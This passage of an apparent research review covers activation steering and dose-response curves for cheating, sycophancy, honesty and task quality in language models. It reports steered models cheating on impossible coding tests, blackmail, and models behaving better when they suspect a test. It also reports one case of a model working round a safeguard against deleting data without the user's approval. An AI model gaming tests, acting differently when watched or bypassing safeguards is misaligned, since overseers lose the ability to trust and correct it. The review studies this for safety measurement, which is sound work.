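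The same author built a vector from stories about AI agents acting with authorization minus stories about agents acting without it, and removed its overlap with "calm". This vector affected cheating about as much as the emotion vectors did, although it is not a pressure-related feature. In seven of nine conditions, the cheating rate rose by between 14 and 52 points from a dose of −0.1 to +0.1, with 100 runs per dose. In the condition with the largest effect, the rates at −0.1, 0 and +0.1 were 20, 65 and 72 per cent. A straight line between the two end points would give 46 per cent at dose zero, and 65 is more than three standard errors above that. This supports a curve that levels off over this range. The model still completed a harmless control task every time, which is evidence against general damage from steering.

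Cheating was easier to predict than to control. The author trained probes to distinguish cheating responses from honest ones, then removed the probes' directions from the residual stream. This changed the cheating rate by at most 10 percentage points in five of six cases. Either adding or removing a single SAE feature linked to cheating raised the rate by about 25 percentage points. This U-shaped response suggests that any interference with the feature disrupted the model's deliberation.

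Grading is the main weakness of these experiments. Two judge models agreed on what counted as cheating with a kappa of 0.44, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Errors that are equally common at every dose flatten a curve but keep its direction. For instance, if a judge gets 20 per cent of both cheating and honest runs wrong, a true rise from 10 to 70 per cent appears as a rise from 26 to 62. Errors that vary with the dose are worse because they can create a bend in the curve. This could happen if steering changes the tone of the responses and the tone influences the judge. Having a person check some runs at every dose would catch this.

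*Under Pressure* (Usman, 2026) found effects that reversed with model size. Two small Qwen 3.5 models had to choose between an honest option and a shortcut. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the probability of the shortcut was 52 per cent without steering, 59 per cent with "pressure" added and 45 per cent with "calm" added. In the 0.8-billion-parameter model, it was 16 per cent without steering, 12 per cent with pressure and 27 per cent with calm. Each model was tested on four prompts, with one dose in each direction. These results suggest opposite trends but are too few to show the shape of either curve.

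The reversal may have little to do with pressure. Usman added the vector at the last layer, with no later layers to process it, so it could only change the model's preference for one answer letter over the other, not its reasoning. Both models also received the same raw dose, 4.0, which was about 12 per cent of the distance between the "pressure" and "calm" activations in the smaller model and 22 per cent in the larger one.

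The vector's name is also misleading. It came from the models' responses to a message saying a narrow shortcut was acceptable, minus their responses to a message asking for the most truthful answer. That contrast sounds more like permission than pressure. When Usman tried such messages without steering, the smaller model used the language of shortcuts in 11 of 20 runs with the permissive message, 3 with a message about an urgent outage, and 2 with a threat to cut the project.

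### Test recognition and newer models

A sweep is uninformative if the model recognises the test and behaves perfectly at every dose. Using an earlier snapshot of the model, as Sofroniew and colleagues did, avoids this problem, but the curve might be different for the model people actually use. In Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that the effects of individual features often changed during later training.

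Models' recognition of tests has become a bigger problem since then. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line added, the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated fell from 34 to 7 per cent. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of its audit transcripts, readings of the model's internals linked its awareness of a test to a specific choice, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

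A dose-response curve can also be misleading if the dose changes how often the model suspects a test. Suppose that a model never blackmails when it suspects a test and does so 80 per cent of the time when it doesn't. If a dose of desperation steering reduces the share of runs in which it suspects a test from 75 to 25 per cent, blackmail rises from 20 to 60 per cent, even though the model is no more willing to blackmail than before. Researchers should therefore record signs that the model suspects a test at each dose, in what it writes and, where possible, in its activations.

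Researchers can also steer directly against a model's recognition that it is being tested. When Anthropic did this in a version of Mythos Preview, the model cooperated modestly more often with harmful instructions and misuse, while deception and power-seeking changed little.

Anthropic's system cards for its next models focus more on monitoring. In the *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the steering experiments target awareness of tests and graders, and the emotion vectors are used to flag behavior. For example, a "feeling bored" probe flagged a run in which the model exploited a finished solution from the project's history and passed its choices off as ordinary engineering. The *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 studies the model's internals with a tool that translates activations into text, so there is no dose to vary. Neither card adds a new curve for a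 pressure-related feature. The *System Card* (September 2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has a section on the models' internals but no heading for steering.

In one case, a safeguard stopped Opus 5 from deleting data, and the model used a workaround without asking the user. Just before it did so, the text readout of its activations referred to the user's approval, which the user had never given. This is a single case, and such readouts can be wrong. But the authorization vector increased cheating in Gemma, and Usman's permissive message produced more shortcuts than urgency or threats did. A large model's representation of having permission may affect its rule-following as much as desperation does, and it would be worth testing both in the same sweep.

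## Measuring honesty: sycophancy, admission of failure and accuracy

"Honesty" can mean at least four things in a steering sweep: not lying, being accurate, keeping a right answer when the user objects, and disclosing shortcuts. Each needs its own curve because a model can do one without another. For example, it can avoid lying and still be wrong, or write a report that contains nothing false but leaves out the shortcut it took.

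| Outcome | What the grader compares | What the score leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Not lying | The model's statement under pressure and its answer to a neutral question | Whether the answer is true |
| Accuracy | The neutral answer and the facts | Whether the model would repeat it under pressure |
| Resisting pressure | The reply and what the user wants to hear | What the model would have said unprompted |
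| Disclosure | The model's report and a record of what it did | Errors about anything else |

### Separating lies from errors

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) scores lying and accuracy separately. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns one checkable proposition, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to misstate it. The test also puts the proposition to the model three times in neutral prompts, and adds two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. A judge model identifies the value each reply states or implies, and a program compares the values.

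The true poverty rate was 11.4 per cent. A model that answers 11.4 to the neutral questions and 4 under pressure has lied, while one that answers 14 every time is honest but inaccurate. "Belief" here means only an answer that the model gives consistently when it is not under pressure.

Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). The models are from early 2025 or before, so their rates of lying are out of date, but the result is a good reason not to use a test of factual knowledge to measure honesty.

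The benchmark's honesty score is 1 minus the share of examples with a lie, so evasive replies and inconsistent beliefs count as not lying. In a dose sweep, the score can therefore rise while the model tells the truth less often. Suppose that at dose zero a model tells the truth in 50 runs out of 100, lies in 40 and evades the question in 10. At a higher dose it tells the truth in 30, lies in 20 and evades in 50. The honesty score rises from 0.6 to 0.8. Plotting the rates of truth, lies and evasion separately avoids this problem.

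The researcher also has to decide whether to steer during the neutral questions. If a dose makes the model worse at recalling poverty rates, comparing its steered statements with its unsteered beliefs would count some errors as lies. Repeating the neutral questions under steering at every dose takes more model runs but helps the researcher distinguish errors from lies.

*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six forms of pressure, including requests to stand by a falsehood the model has already told and requests to make up statistics. None covers shortcuts that the model doesn't mention, because Ren and colleagues deliberately count only false statements, not omissions. Their automatic scores agreed with human labels on 86.4 per cent of 150 checked examples, which is good enough to detect a large effect of steering but not to trust a change of a few points.

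### Flattery and harshness in Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew and colleagues measured how Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded to users with unlikely beliefs, and whether it held its position when they pushed back. They scored sycophancy and harshness separately. Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector made the model more sycophantic. Subtracting any of the three made it less sycophantic but harsher. Adding the "desperate", "angry" or "afraid" vector also made it harsher, but the effect on sycophancy depended on the dose.

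In one example, a user believed their paintings predicted the future. Without steering, the model politely explained the role of coincidence and suggested sealing a dated painting in front of a witness. With +0.1 of "loving", it called the paintings a "profound gift" and suggested painting hopeful things. With −0.1 of "loving", it gave much the same arguments as the unsteered model, but more bluntly.

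The loving reply would probably pass a test for lies. It says the user may have extraordinary intuition but stops short of saying that the paintings foretell events, so a strict judge might record it as no clear answer. To measure sycophancy, a grader therefore needs to consider what the reply encourages the user to believe.

Subtracting calm, at a steering strength of −0.1, instead made the model swear at the user, announce that they were having a mental breakdown, and tell them in capitals to see a psychiatrist immediately. The model diagnosed psychosis from a few sentences without being sycophantic, so a low sycophancy score doesn't rule out confident claims that the model has no basis for.

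Calm steering also reduced blackmail and cheating on impossible coding tasks, so no single dose is best for both cheating and sycophancy. The sum of such outcomes can reverse direction even though neither outcome does. The rates below are fictional.

| Dose of "calm" | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0 | +0.05 | +0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating (%) | 65 | 48 | 30 | 14 | 10 |
| Sycophancy (%) | 4 | 8 | 14 | 24 | 45 |
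| Sum | 69 | 56 | 44 | 38 | 55 |
| Sum, counting sycophancy twice | 73 | 64 | 58 | 62 | 100 |

Both sums form a U, so an overall "good behaviour" score based on either would form an inverted U. The location of the peak depends on how bad the researcher thinks sycophancy is, even though the peak would look like evidence for an optimal level of calm. In this example, counting sycophancy twice moves the best dose from +0.05 to zero.

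### Cheating with and without visible distress

On the list-summing task, either adding the "desperate" vector or subtracting the "calm" vector made Sonnet cheat every time, but the transcripts Sofroniew and colleagues published from the two conditions read very differently.

The model steered toward desperation wrote composed, technical prose. It observed that the test lists rose in equal steps, called the formula for summing such lists the key insight, and wrote code that checked ten positions before applying it. A list that broke the pattern anywhere else would silently produce a wrong sum. With calm subtracted, the model interrupted itself in capitals, asked whether it was "supposed to CHEAT", and celebrated when the tests passed. Its code used the same shortcut but checked the first 100 elements.

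These are single transcripts, but Sofroniew and colleagues found that visible agitation generally increased with the dose. A reader looking for distress would catch only one of these two cheats.

A difference in tone can distort a comparison between vectors. Suppose that two vectors each lead to a misleading final report in 70 per cent of runs, but reports under one sound agitated and reports under the other sound composed. If a judge model catches 90 per cent of the agitated misleading reports but only half of the composed ones, the measured rates will be 63 and 35 per cent.

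A better method is to give the grader the code and a list of what an honest report must mention, and ask which items the report contains. The grader should also grade the model's reasoning separately from its message to the user. The agitated model's reasoning was quite explicit about the cheating, which might help a developer who monitors the reasoning but doesn't help a user who sees only the final message.

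### Arousal, refusal and agreement

Sun and colleagues steered along valence and arousal axes instead of vectors for particular emotions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the tone of the writing followed the valence dose closely. At full strength, positive steering raised the text's valence by 0.75 on a five-point scale and negative steering lowered it by 0.73.

Arousal steering also changed how often the model refused requests, in both directions. The table shows the results on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Its last row gives the change in the log ratio of the probability that the reply starts with a typical refusal word to the probability that it starts with a typical compliance word.

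| Arousal steering (raw coefficient) | −0.30 | −0.10 | 0 | +0.10 | +0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests refused (%) | 93.5 | 90.0 | 86.5 | 82.5 | 59.5 |
| Change in log ratio | +5.20 | +1.89 | 0 | −2.18 | −5.63 |

The refusal rate falls at every step, and much faster on the right of the curve, while the log ratio falls almost evenly. Much of the bend in the refusal curve probably comes from measuring in percentages, since a model that already refuses 86.5 per cent of requests has little room to refuse more. Steering along random directions changed refusal by at most 2 to 3 percentage points.

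Refusal moved the same way in Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. In Qwen3-14B, it fell from 95.5 per cent at the lowest arousal dose to 67.0 per cent at the highest. More refusal isn't always better. On XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, lowering Llama's arousal to −0.45 raised refusals from 8 to 86 per cent, although much of the model's text was abnormal at doses that strong.

To measure sycophancy, Sun and colleagues used multiple-choice questions in which the user first states an opinion, and counted how often the model chose the same side. On questions about politics, Llama agreed with the user 61 per cent of the time at an arousal dose of −0.30, 78 per cent without steering and 84 per cent at +0.30. The changes were similar but mostly smaller on two other sets of questions, one about philosophy and one about language research.

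Steering valence had less consistent effects. On the political questions, a dose of −0.30 cut agreement from 78 to 47 per cent. On the language-research questions, agreement fell from 97 per cent to 91 with negative steering and to 85 with positive steering. The three doses form an inverted U, but agreement without steering was so close to 100 per cent that it could hardly have risen.

These results seem to conflict with those from Sonnet, since lowering arousal reduced sycophancy in Llama but adding calm increased it in Sonnet. This may be because "calm" is pleasant as well as low in arousal, and the pleasantness may matter more. The effects of "happy" and "loving" in Sonnet are consistent with this, as is the effect of negative valence on Llama's political answers. The tests also differ a great deal, since Llama chose options on a political survey, while Sonnet replied to someone who believes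 in prophetic paintings.

### The opening words of a refusal

Sun and colleagues suggest that steering changes refusal by changing how likely the model is to use certain words, a mechanism they call lexical mediation. In Llama, 77.1 per cent of refusals contained "I can't", while no compliant replies did. Words typical of refusals lie towards the unpleasant, low-arousal part of the model's valence-arousal plane. Raising arousal makes these words less likely, and the rest of the reply follows from its opening.

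To test this, they picked 21 tokens (words or word pieces) typical of refusing or complying. They recorded the model's scores for these tokens at the first position of the reply, then held the scores at those values for the rest of the reply. Refusals dropped from 86.5 to 26.0 per cent. Doing the same with 21 random tokens had no effect.

The experiment is decent evidence that refusal depends on these words, but weaker evidence that steering works only through them. With the scores held fixed, an arousal dose of −0.10 still raised refusals from 26.0 to 44.0 per cent, a bigger change than the same dose made without the restriction. (The dose may have affected the first-position scores before they were fixed.) The random tokens are also an imperfect control, because they probably had low scores to begin with, whereas holding a word like "I" at a high score throughout a reply could garble it.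 Sun and colleagues don't claim that this is the only mechanism.

If they are even partly right, some of steering's effect on sycophancy may also be a preference for agreeable words. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) found this problem with sycophancy vectors. At extreme doses the model tended to answer "Agree" to everything, including the 100 questions out of 300 where the sycophantic answer was "Disagree". On those 100, measured sycophancy fell as the dose rose, although the model's open-ended replies were still strongly sycophantic.

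This could create a false peak. If "Agree" is the sycophantic answer to the other 200 questions, a model that sides with the user 80 per cent of the time on both kinds of question scores 80, while a model that answers "Agree" every time scores 67. The curve would then fall as the model became more agreeable. Plotting the two kinds of question separately would reveal this. A breakdown can also look like an improvement. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) treats a rate that collapses to about 50 per cent on two-option questions as a sign of excessive steering.

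Sycophancy may not be a single outcome, even when it is measured with good questions. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) steered two models with one vector for agreeing with false facts and another for agreeing with opinions. In Gemma-3-12B, the two vectors had about the same effect on both kinds of agreement, and the rates rose almost linearly from 63 to 82 per cent. In Llama-3.1-8B, the opinion vector changed agreement with opinions by up to 59 points, but the factual vector changed it by only 19.

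A sweep should also include users who are right, because otherwise a model that contradicts everyone would get a perfect score for resisting pressure. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) cites work that included this check. In that work, vectors for doubting and scrutinising personas reduced sycophancy 68 to 98 per cent as much as a purpose-built vector did, and the model stayed accurate when the user was correct.

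### Joy, anger and false premises

*Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025) also tested Llama 3.1 8B on questions that contain a falsehood without asking the model to agree with it, such as what Google was originally called, given that Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak developed it. Steering towards either joy or anger made the model less likely to correct the false premise. Steering towards joy also made it easier to persuade the model to answer forbidden requests. Prompting the model to be joyful had the same effect, so the vector itself is probably not the cause.

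A model can correct a false premise and still answer inaccurately. In its answer to the Google question, the angry model pointed out that Jobs and Wozniak founded Apple, but then named one of Google's founders as "Larry Mullen" and refused to name the other, whom it called an idiot. A grader checking only whether the model rejected the premise would mark this answer as a success.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues also found that automatic judges have trouble grading emotional text. On a question about a stereotype, the model steered towards joy identified the misconception, but wrote so much about the happy experiences after the fall of the Berlin Wall that the judge marked its answer wrong. Some of the apparent loss of resistance to false premises may come from the grading. These tests compared steered with unsteered models and did not vary the dose, so they provide evidence for the direction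 of the effect but not for the shape of the dose-response curve.

### Steering towards honesty itself

Sweeps of honesty vectors show whether the four outcomes move together when a researcher tries to improve one of them, although these vectors are not pressure-related features. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3.6-27B and Llama-3.3-70B in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They told the model that it had made a mistake in an earlier session, such as missing a security hole in a code review, and had the affected user ask about it. The system prompt ended with an instruction either to report truthfully or to deflect. A judge compared each reply with a record of what the model had to disclose and scored it from 0 (confident deception) to 100 (full disclosure), so leaving something out counted as dishonest.

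Herbster and colleagues built the vector from the model's honest and dishonest replies and applied it in three ways. One adds the same amount at every token. The other two change only tokens whose honesty reading falls below a threshold. One of these moves the reading to a target value, and the other reflects it across the threshold. The first and third columns show disclosure when the prompt told the model to deflect. MMLU tests general knowledge.

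| Steering | Qwen: disclosure | Qwen: MASK honesty (%) | Llama: disclosure | Llama: MASK honesty (%) | Llama: MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 63.2 | 24 | 53.6 | 82.2 |
| Same amount everywhere | 80 | 78.8 | 75 | 77.1 | about 69 |
| To a target | 66 | 78.4 | 77 | 81.2 | 65.8 |
| Reflected | 54 | 76.0 | 62 | 75.5 | 78.9 |

In Qwen, the three methods score almost equally well on MASK but differ by as much as 26 points in disclosure, a difference that MASK alone would have missed. In Llama, the method that improved honesty most also reduced accuracy most, lowering the exam score by about 16 points. The same method lowered Qwen's score by less than a point, so the trade-off is not inevitable.

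The vector may also act partly on the instruction to deflect. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the reply tokens and not the prompt, Qwen's best disclosure score fell from 80 to 47. They think steering the prompt weakens the malicious instruction before the model starts to write. That would still be useful, but it might not work on a model that hides a mistake without being told to. Evidence from elsewhere is fairly encouraging, however. In a social deduction game where deception helps the impostors win, steering Llama's impostors towards honesty raised the other side's win rate from 49 per cent to 80 or 95 per cent, depending on the method.

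For all three methods, Qwen's best disclosure score came at the highest dose that Herbster and colleagues tried, so the sweep can't show whether disclosure would have kept rising, levelled off or fallen at higher doses. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tested much larger doses of a "truth" direction, in one sweep up to 1.37 times the median length of the residual stream, which is 27 times the usual dose in Sonnet. One of its curves fell at the largest dose, but the paper attributes the fall to degradation of the model, so it isn't evidence that a model can have too much honesty.

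## Measuring task quality: reasoning, code and multi-step work

The textbook law is about performance, so a steering sweep can test it most directly by measuring task quality. The most explicit claim of an inverted U comes from Sun, Li and colleagues, whose E-STEER method sets a model's valence, arousal and dominance through SAE features. They report one inverted U for reasoning and code, and another for an agent's overall success. But the rise towards the peak is small, and part of it may come from the model finishing more of its answers rather than reasoning better.

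### The E-STEER experiments

Sun, Li and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, at layer 17. They discuss settings of 0, ±3, ±6 and ±9 on E-STEER's scale of −10 to +10. They tested the model on logic problems (LogiQA 2.0), short programs (HumanEval), mathematics (MATH), story-writing and harmful requests. They turned random sampling off, so repeating a run would give the same answer.

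The agent built for multi-step work has three modules. A planner writes the plan and revises it if necessary, an executor carries it out, and a decider checks the plans and chooses the final answer. The agent worked on questions from HotpotQA and GAIA and on a set of science problems.

On logic, code and mathematics, success peaked at an arousal setting of +3, where it was 4.7 per cent higher than at the neutral setting of 0. The agent's overall success also peaked at +3, where it was 16.7 per cent higher than at neutral. Other outcomes were best at other settings.

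| Outcome | Best valence | Best arousal | Best dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on logic, code and mathematics | Positive | +3 | −6 to +3, depending on the task |
| Lowest safety risk | −3 | −3 | +6 |
| Agent: executable plans | −3 | −3 | Positive |
| Agent: gain from replanning | −3 | −6 | +3 |
| Agent: choice of final answer | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| Agent: overall success | −3 | +3 | +3 |

Even within one study of one model, the best level of arousal ranges from −6 to +3. Some of the gains are tiny. At its best arousal setting, the planner produced only 0.3 per cent more executable plans than at neutral, which is too small a gain to suggest that calm helps planning. The effects on safety are larger. Risk was 21.7 per cent lower at an arousal of −3 and 52.7 per cent lower at a valence of −3. At high dominance, the model appeared safer partly because it gave a generic "I cannot answer".

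Two of the agent scores also depend on the executor's confidence in its own work. The gain from replanning is the rise in that confidence, and a final choice counts as "rational" if it is the candidate with the highest confidence. Steering could make a model more confident without making it more accurate, so overall success is the safer measure.

### How good is the evidence for a peak?

All of these gains are relative. In one version of the logic test, success rose from 57.5 per cent at neutral valence to 60.7 per cent at both +3 and +6. Sun, Li and colleagues report this gain of 3.2 percentage points as a 5.6 per cent improvement. From the same starting level, the 4.7 per cent gain for arousal would be 2.7 points.

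The text reports neither error bars nor the number of questions per dose. If the answers at two doses were independent, each dose would need about 2,700 questions for the gap between 57.5 and 60.2 per cent to equal two standard errors. Asking the same questions at both doses reduces that number, but HumanEval has only 164 problems. The reported gain is also probably too high because it comes from the best of several settings.

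*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) plots wrong answers against dose for seven combinations of model and random seed, with 60 completions per condition. At that sample size, the noise was large compared with the effects, which did not follow a consistent curve. Without the error bars, a reader might have mistaken the noise for several peaks, but the paper concludes that the effects are not reliable evidence either way.

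Only a few doses show the falling side of the E-STEER curves. If success peaks at +3, only +6 and +9 can show it falling. In the logic test above, success was the same at +3 and +6, so only +9 shows a fall. When Sun, Li and colleagues repeated the experiments on gpt-oss-20B, a larger open-weight model, its output became unstable at ±9 on valence and dominance. The fall at +9 may therefore come from the model breaking down. They don't report this instability for arousal.

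The researchers had expected performance to follow an inverted U as arousal increased. They cite Yerkes and Dodson's 1908 paper for the claim that excessive arousal can impair performance, although that paper measured neither. Under the original law, the best level of arousal is also lower on harder tasks, but here higher arousal helped at every level of difficulty. The best valence and dominance did change with difficulty, but the law doesn't cover either.

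There is better evidence that the chosen features affect performance at all. Sun, Li and colleagues found similar trends on other datasets, with random sampling turned on, and in gpt-oss-20B. On the logic problems, the gap between the best and worst scores along valence was 34.1 per cent of the average score with the chosen features and 3.4 per cent with random ones. E-STEER scales every steering vector to the length of the hidden state, so vector length alone probably doesn't explain the large gap.

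This control is less convincing for arousal. Variation fell by 70.9 per cent across all three dimensions, but by 90 per cent for valence alone. If 70.9 is the average of the three reductions, the other two average about 61 per cent, so random features still produced roughly two-fifths of the variation in arousal and dominance. The 3.4 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to arousal, the dimension that the Yerkes-Dodson law is about.

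Most of the 34.1 per cent difference between the best and worst settings also seems to come from bad settings lowering scores, rather than good ones raising them. If the average score was around 50 per cent, the difference was about 17 points, but the best valence setting in the sampled logic test scored only about 3 points above neutral.

### Wrong answers and unfinished answers

Sun, Li and colleagues measured an "answer validity rate", the percentage of runs that produced a readable answer, right or wrong, within a fixed length limit. On the objective tasks, this rate was 33.1 per cent higher at positive valence than at negative valence. Across arousal levels, the rate was U-shaped, with its lowest point at −3.

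If the share of runs that finished was rising from −3 upwards, it was higher at +3 than at 0. Sun, Li and colleagues suggest that strong activation makes the model stop reasoning early, which would help it stay within the limit. The success rate could then peak at +3 even if the model reasoned no better there. These fictional results, for 500 questions at each setting, show how that could happen.

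| Arousal setting | −3 | 0 | +3 | +9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 210 | 240 | 252 | 198 |
| Wrong | 140 | 160 | 168 | 252 |
| Unfinished | 150 | 100 | 80 | 50 |
| Right, % of all | 42 | 48 | 50 | 40 |
| Right, % of finished | 60 | 60 | 60 | 44 |

Success rises by 5 per cent between steering strengths 0 and +3, close to the gain that E-STEER reports, but only because 20 more runs finish within the limit. With a longer limit, the peak at +3 would disappear. At +9, the extra finished runs hide some of the loss of accuracy.

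This may not have happened in E-STEER, but the published success rates can't rule it out. The paper defines success as accuracy, or for code as passing the tests, but doesn't specify whether an unfinished answer counts as a failure. This also matters for dominance, where the model gave the fewest valid answers at +3, which was also the best setting for mathematics. If unfinished answers count as failures, the model did well despite finishing less often, but if they are excluded, it may have finished mainly the easier problems.

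A researcher should plot right, wrong and unfinished answers separately and, if possible, raise the length limit until nearly every run finishes at every dose. Accuracy among finished answers isn't enough by itself, because the set of finished questions changes with the dose. A fairer comparison uses only the questions the model finished at every dose.

Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, found the same problem in Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They used Auto Steer, a tool that picks SAE features to match a plain-language description, and tested the models on 171 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Averaged over 14 descriptions, steering cut accuracy from 64 to 46 per cent in the smaller model and from 86 to 73 per cent in the larger one. They marked responses without an answer tag as wrong, and found that these responses tended to be incoherent.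 The drop in accuracy therefore includes both wrong answers and responses without a tagged answer.

Sprejer and colleagues steered the smaller model to be "emotional", which cut its accuracy to 33 per cent (guessing would give 25). It scored 1.8 out of 5 for coherence. Prompting for the same 14 styles caused no overall loss of accuracy, so an emotional style does not itself seem to be the problem. The study did not vary the steering strength, so its results can't show at what point performance starts to fall.

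### A sweep with ten repeats

The most carefully repeated capability sweep of emotion vectors used a much smaller model. In *The Psychology of an AI Hacker*, Mayoral-Vilches, Osuna and Cornago (2026) steered a 4-billion-parameter security model and counted how many of 171 guided subtasks it solved. They repeated the main conditions with ten random seeds, included an unrelated vector, "docile", as a placebo, and reported confidence intervals.

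Adding the "calm" vector at 0.2 times the residual stream's length raised the score by 6.4 percentage points with one seed. The average gain was 2.9 points after three seeds, 1.4 after five and 2.1 after ten. The 95 per cent interval after ten seeds ran from −0.5 to +4.7, so the result is compatible with no effect. The one-seed estimate was about three times the ten-seed estimate.

"Desperate" did about as well as "calm", with gains of 2.0 points in one set of ten runs and 1.6 in another, although the two vectors point in partly opposite directions (their cosine similarity is −0.41). The placebo scored 0.7 points below the unsteered model. If the gains from both emotion vectors are real, a single curve of performance against arousal would have to dip in the middle, where the textbook curve peaks. The results don't support that peak, though the gains are too uncertain to establish a dip.

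Steering against "calm" at layer 15 lowered the score by 7.1 points at a dose of −0.2 and by 11.2 points, or 71 per cent of the unsteered score, at −0.3. The interval for the larger loss runs from 9.1 to 13.2 points, so removing calm almost certainly did harm at this layer. The effect of adding calm is less clear. The score was highest at +0.2 and fell below the unsteered level at +0.4, but Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues noticed that the model's writing deteriorated at doses above 0.35, so the final drop may be due to incoherence. Most nonzero doses in this sweep also had only three seeds.

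The curve therefore suggests that task quality rises steeply up to dose zero, then rises slightly or levels off. Subtracting calm and adding desperation again seem to be different interventions, since subtracting calm greatly reduced quality and adding desperation did not. The comparison is imperfect because the desperation runs steered layer 21, where subtracting calm also reduced quality less.

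### Pressure from words and surroundings

Other researchers have looked for the inverted U by varying the prompt. In *StressPrompt*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) wrote 100 system prompts based on theories of stress and had 20 people rate how stressful each was from 1 to 10. They then tested several models with prompts from each level. They report that moderately stressful prompts gave the best results on most tasks, in line with the Yerkes-Dodson law.

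Their scores don't fit this summary neatly. Llama-3-8B got 27 to 29 per cent on MMLU at stress levels 1 to 3, 56 per cent at level 5 and 53 per cent at level 10. The drop after level 5 is smaller than the standard deviation between prompts, which was 4 to 8 points over that range, so the scores look more like a jump followed by a plateau. The low scores are also suspiciously close to guessing, given that the slightly newer Llama 3.1 8B scored 64 per cent without steering in Sprejer and colleagues' experiment. The milder prompts may have disrupted the answer format.

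On mathematics, Llama-3-8B scored 0.04 per cent at stress level 1 and peaked at 2.93 per cent at level 6. It is a poor subject for a study of peak performance because it got 97 per cent of the problems wrong even at its best. Phi-3-mini scored between 69.8 and 70.1 per cent on MMLU at every stress level, and 70.3 per cent with an ordinary prompt.

Even a clean peak in these scores would not be evidence about steering, because prompts at different stress levels also differ in wording, subject and perhaps how much effort they imply is expected, while steering leaves the text unchanged. Shen and colleagues found a direction in the models' activations that separated stressful prompts from relaxed ones. This shows that the prompts changed the models' internal state, but not that the change affected the scores. They could have tested this by adding that direction to the activations under a neutral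 prompt.

*The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (Pasichnyk, 2026) varied the agents' surroundings instead. Sixteen agents run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet gathered food on a grid, and each had to use up some food as "upkeep" every turn or die. Pasichnyk reports that cooperation, measured by the number of trades, peaked at medium scarcity. The table also gives the number of trades per ten turns.

| Upkeep | Trades | Turns | Trades per 10 turns | Social actions (%) |
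|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (first run) | 11 | 60 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 2 (second run) | 12 | 60 | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 12 | 60 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 29 | 60 | 4.8 | 8.4 |
| 6 | 16 | 58 | 2.8 | 6.5 |
| 7 | 8 | 20 | 4.0 | 9.5 |

The game at the highest upkeep lasted only 20 turns because the agents starved. They traded almost as often per turn as at the supposed optimum, and social actions made up a larger share of their actions. Pasichnyk prefers the raw count because the share rests on fewer actions when agents die early. But early deaths also reduce the raw count, regardless of how cooperative the agents were. Each upkeep above 2 also had only one run, so the peak of 29 trades could be a fluke, as Pasichnyk's list of limitations makes fairly clear.

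This simulation provides even less evidence about steering than StressPrompt does. Scarcity changes which actions are useful, so an agent could have good reason to trade more when food is short without representing more desperation. Pasichnyk did not measure the model's activations, and trading is a different outcome from task quality.

An experiment with more repetitions found no significant average effect of emotion on models' decisions. In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had models imagine an emotional scene and then play a card game in which the decks with the biggest immediate rewards lose money in the long run. They ran each configuration 18 times. In some settings, anger made the models less sensitive to penalties or quicker to settle on a few decks. This experiment also changed the text instead of steering activations,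 so, like the two claimed peaks, it is not evidence about steering.

### Larger models

Very few sweeps measure how pressure-related vectors affect capability in larger models, and no such curve appears to have been published for a frontier model. The coding tasks used on Claude Sonnet 4.5 cannot be used to measure one, because no genuine solution could pass them. Research on emotion vectors in larger open-weight models usually studies something else. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, extracted 171 vectors from Gemma-2-27B and studied how they relate to one another. *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026) varied the steering strength in a Qwen model with about 70 billion parameters, but scored how emotional the text was. Emotional intensity rose with the dose, which is a useful manipulation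 check but doesn't show how steering affected work quality.

Sweeps of other vectors mostly show capability holding steady or falling. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that MMLU scores fell as they steered more strongly towards "evil". *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), whose three vectors include an "emotional" one, tested eleven strengths and found the best MMLU accuracy between 0 and 2. Because that range includes zero, the result is compatible with either a small benefit from steering or none.

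*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a procedure worth copying. It tests every model at every dose on the same 2,000 MMLU questions and reports the change from the unsteered score in percentage points. With 2,000 questions, each score has a standard error of about one percentage point, and reusing the same questions makes comparisons between doses more precise. Tests of a frontier model would need harder questions than those in MMLU or HumanEval, so that scores have room to rise.

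## Choosing dose levels, controls and sample size

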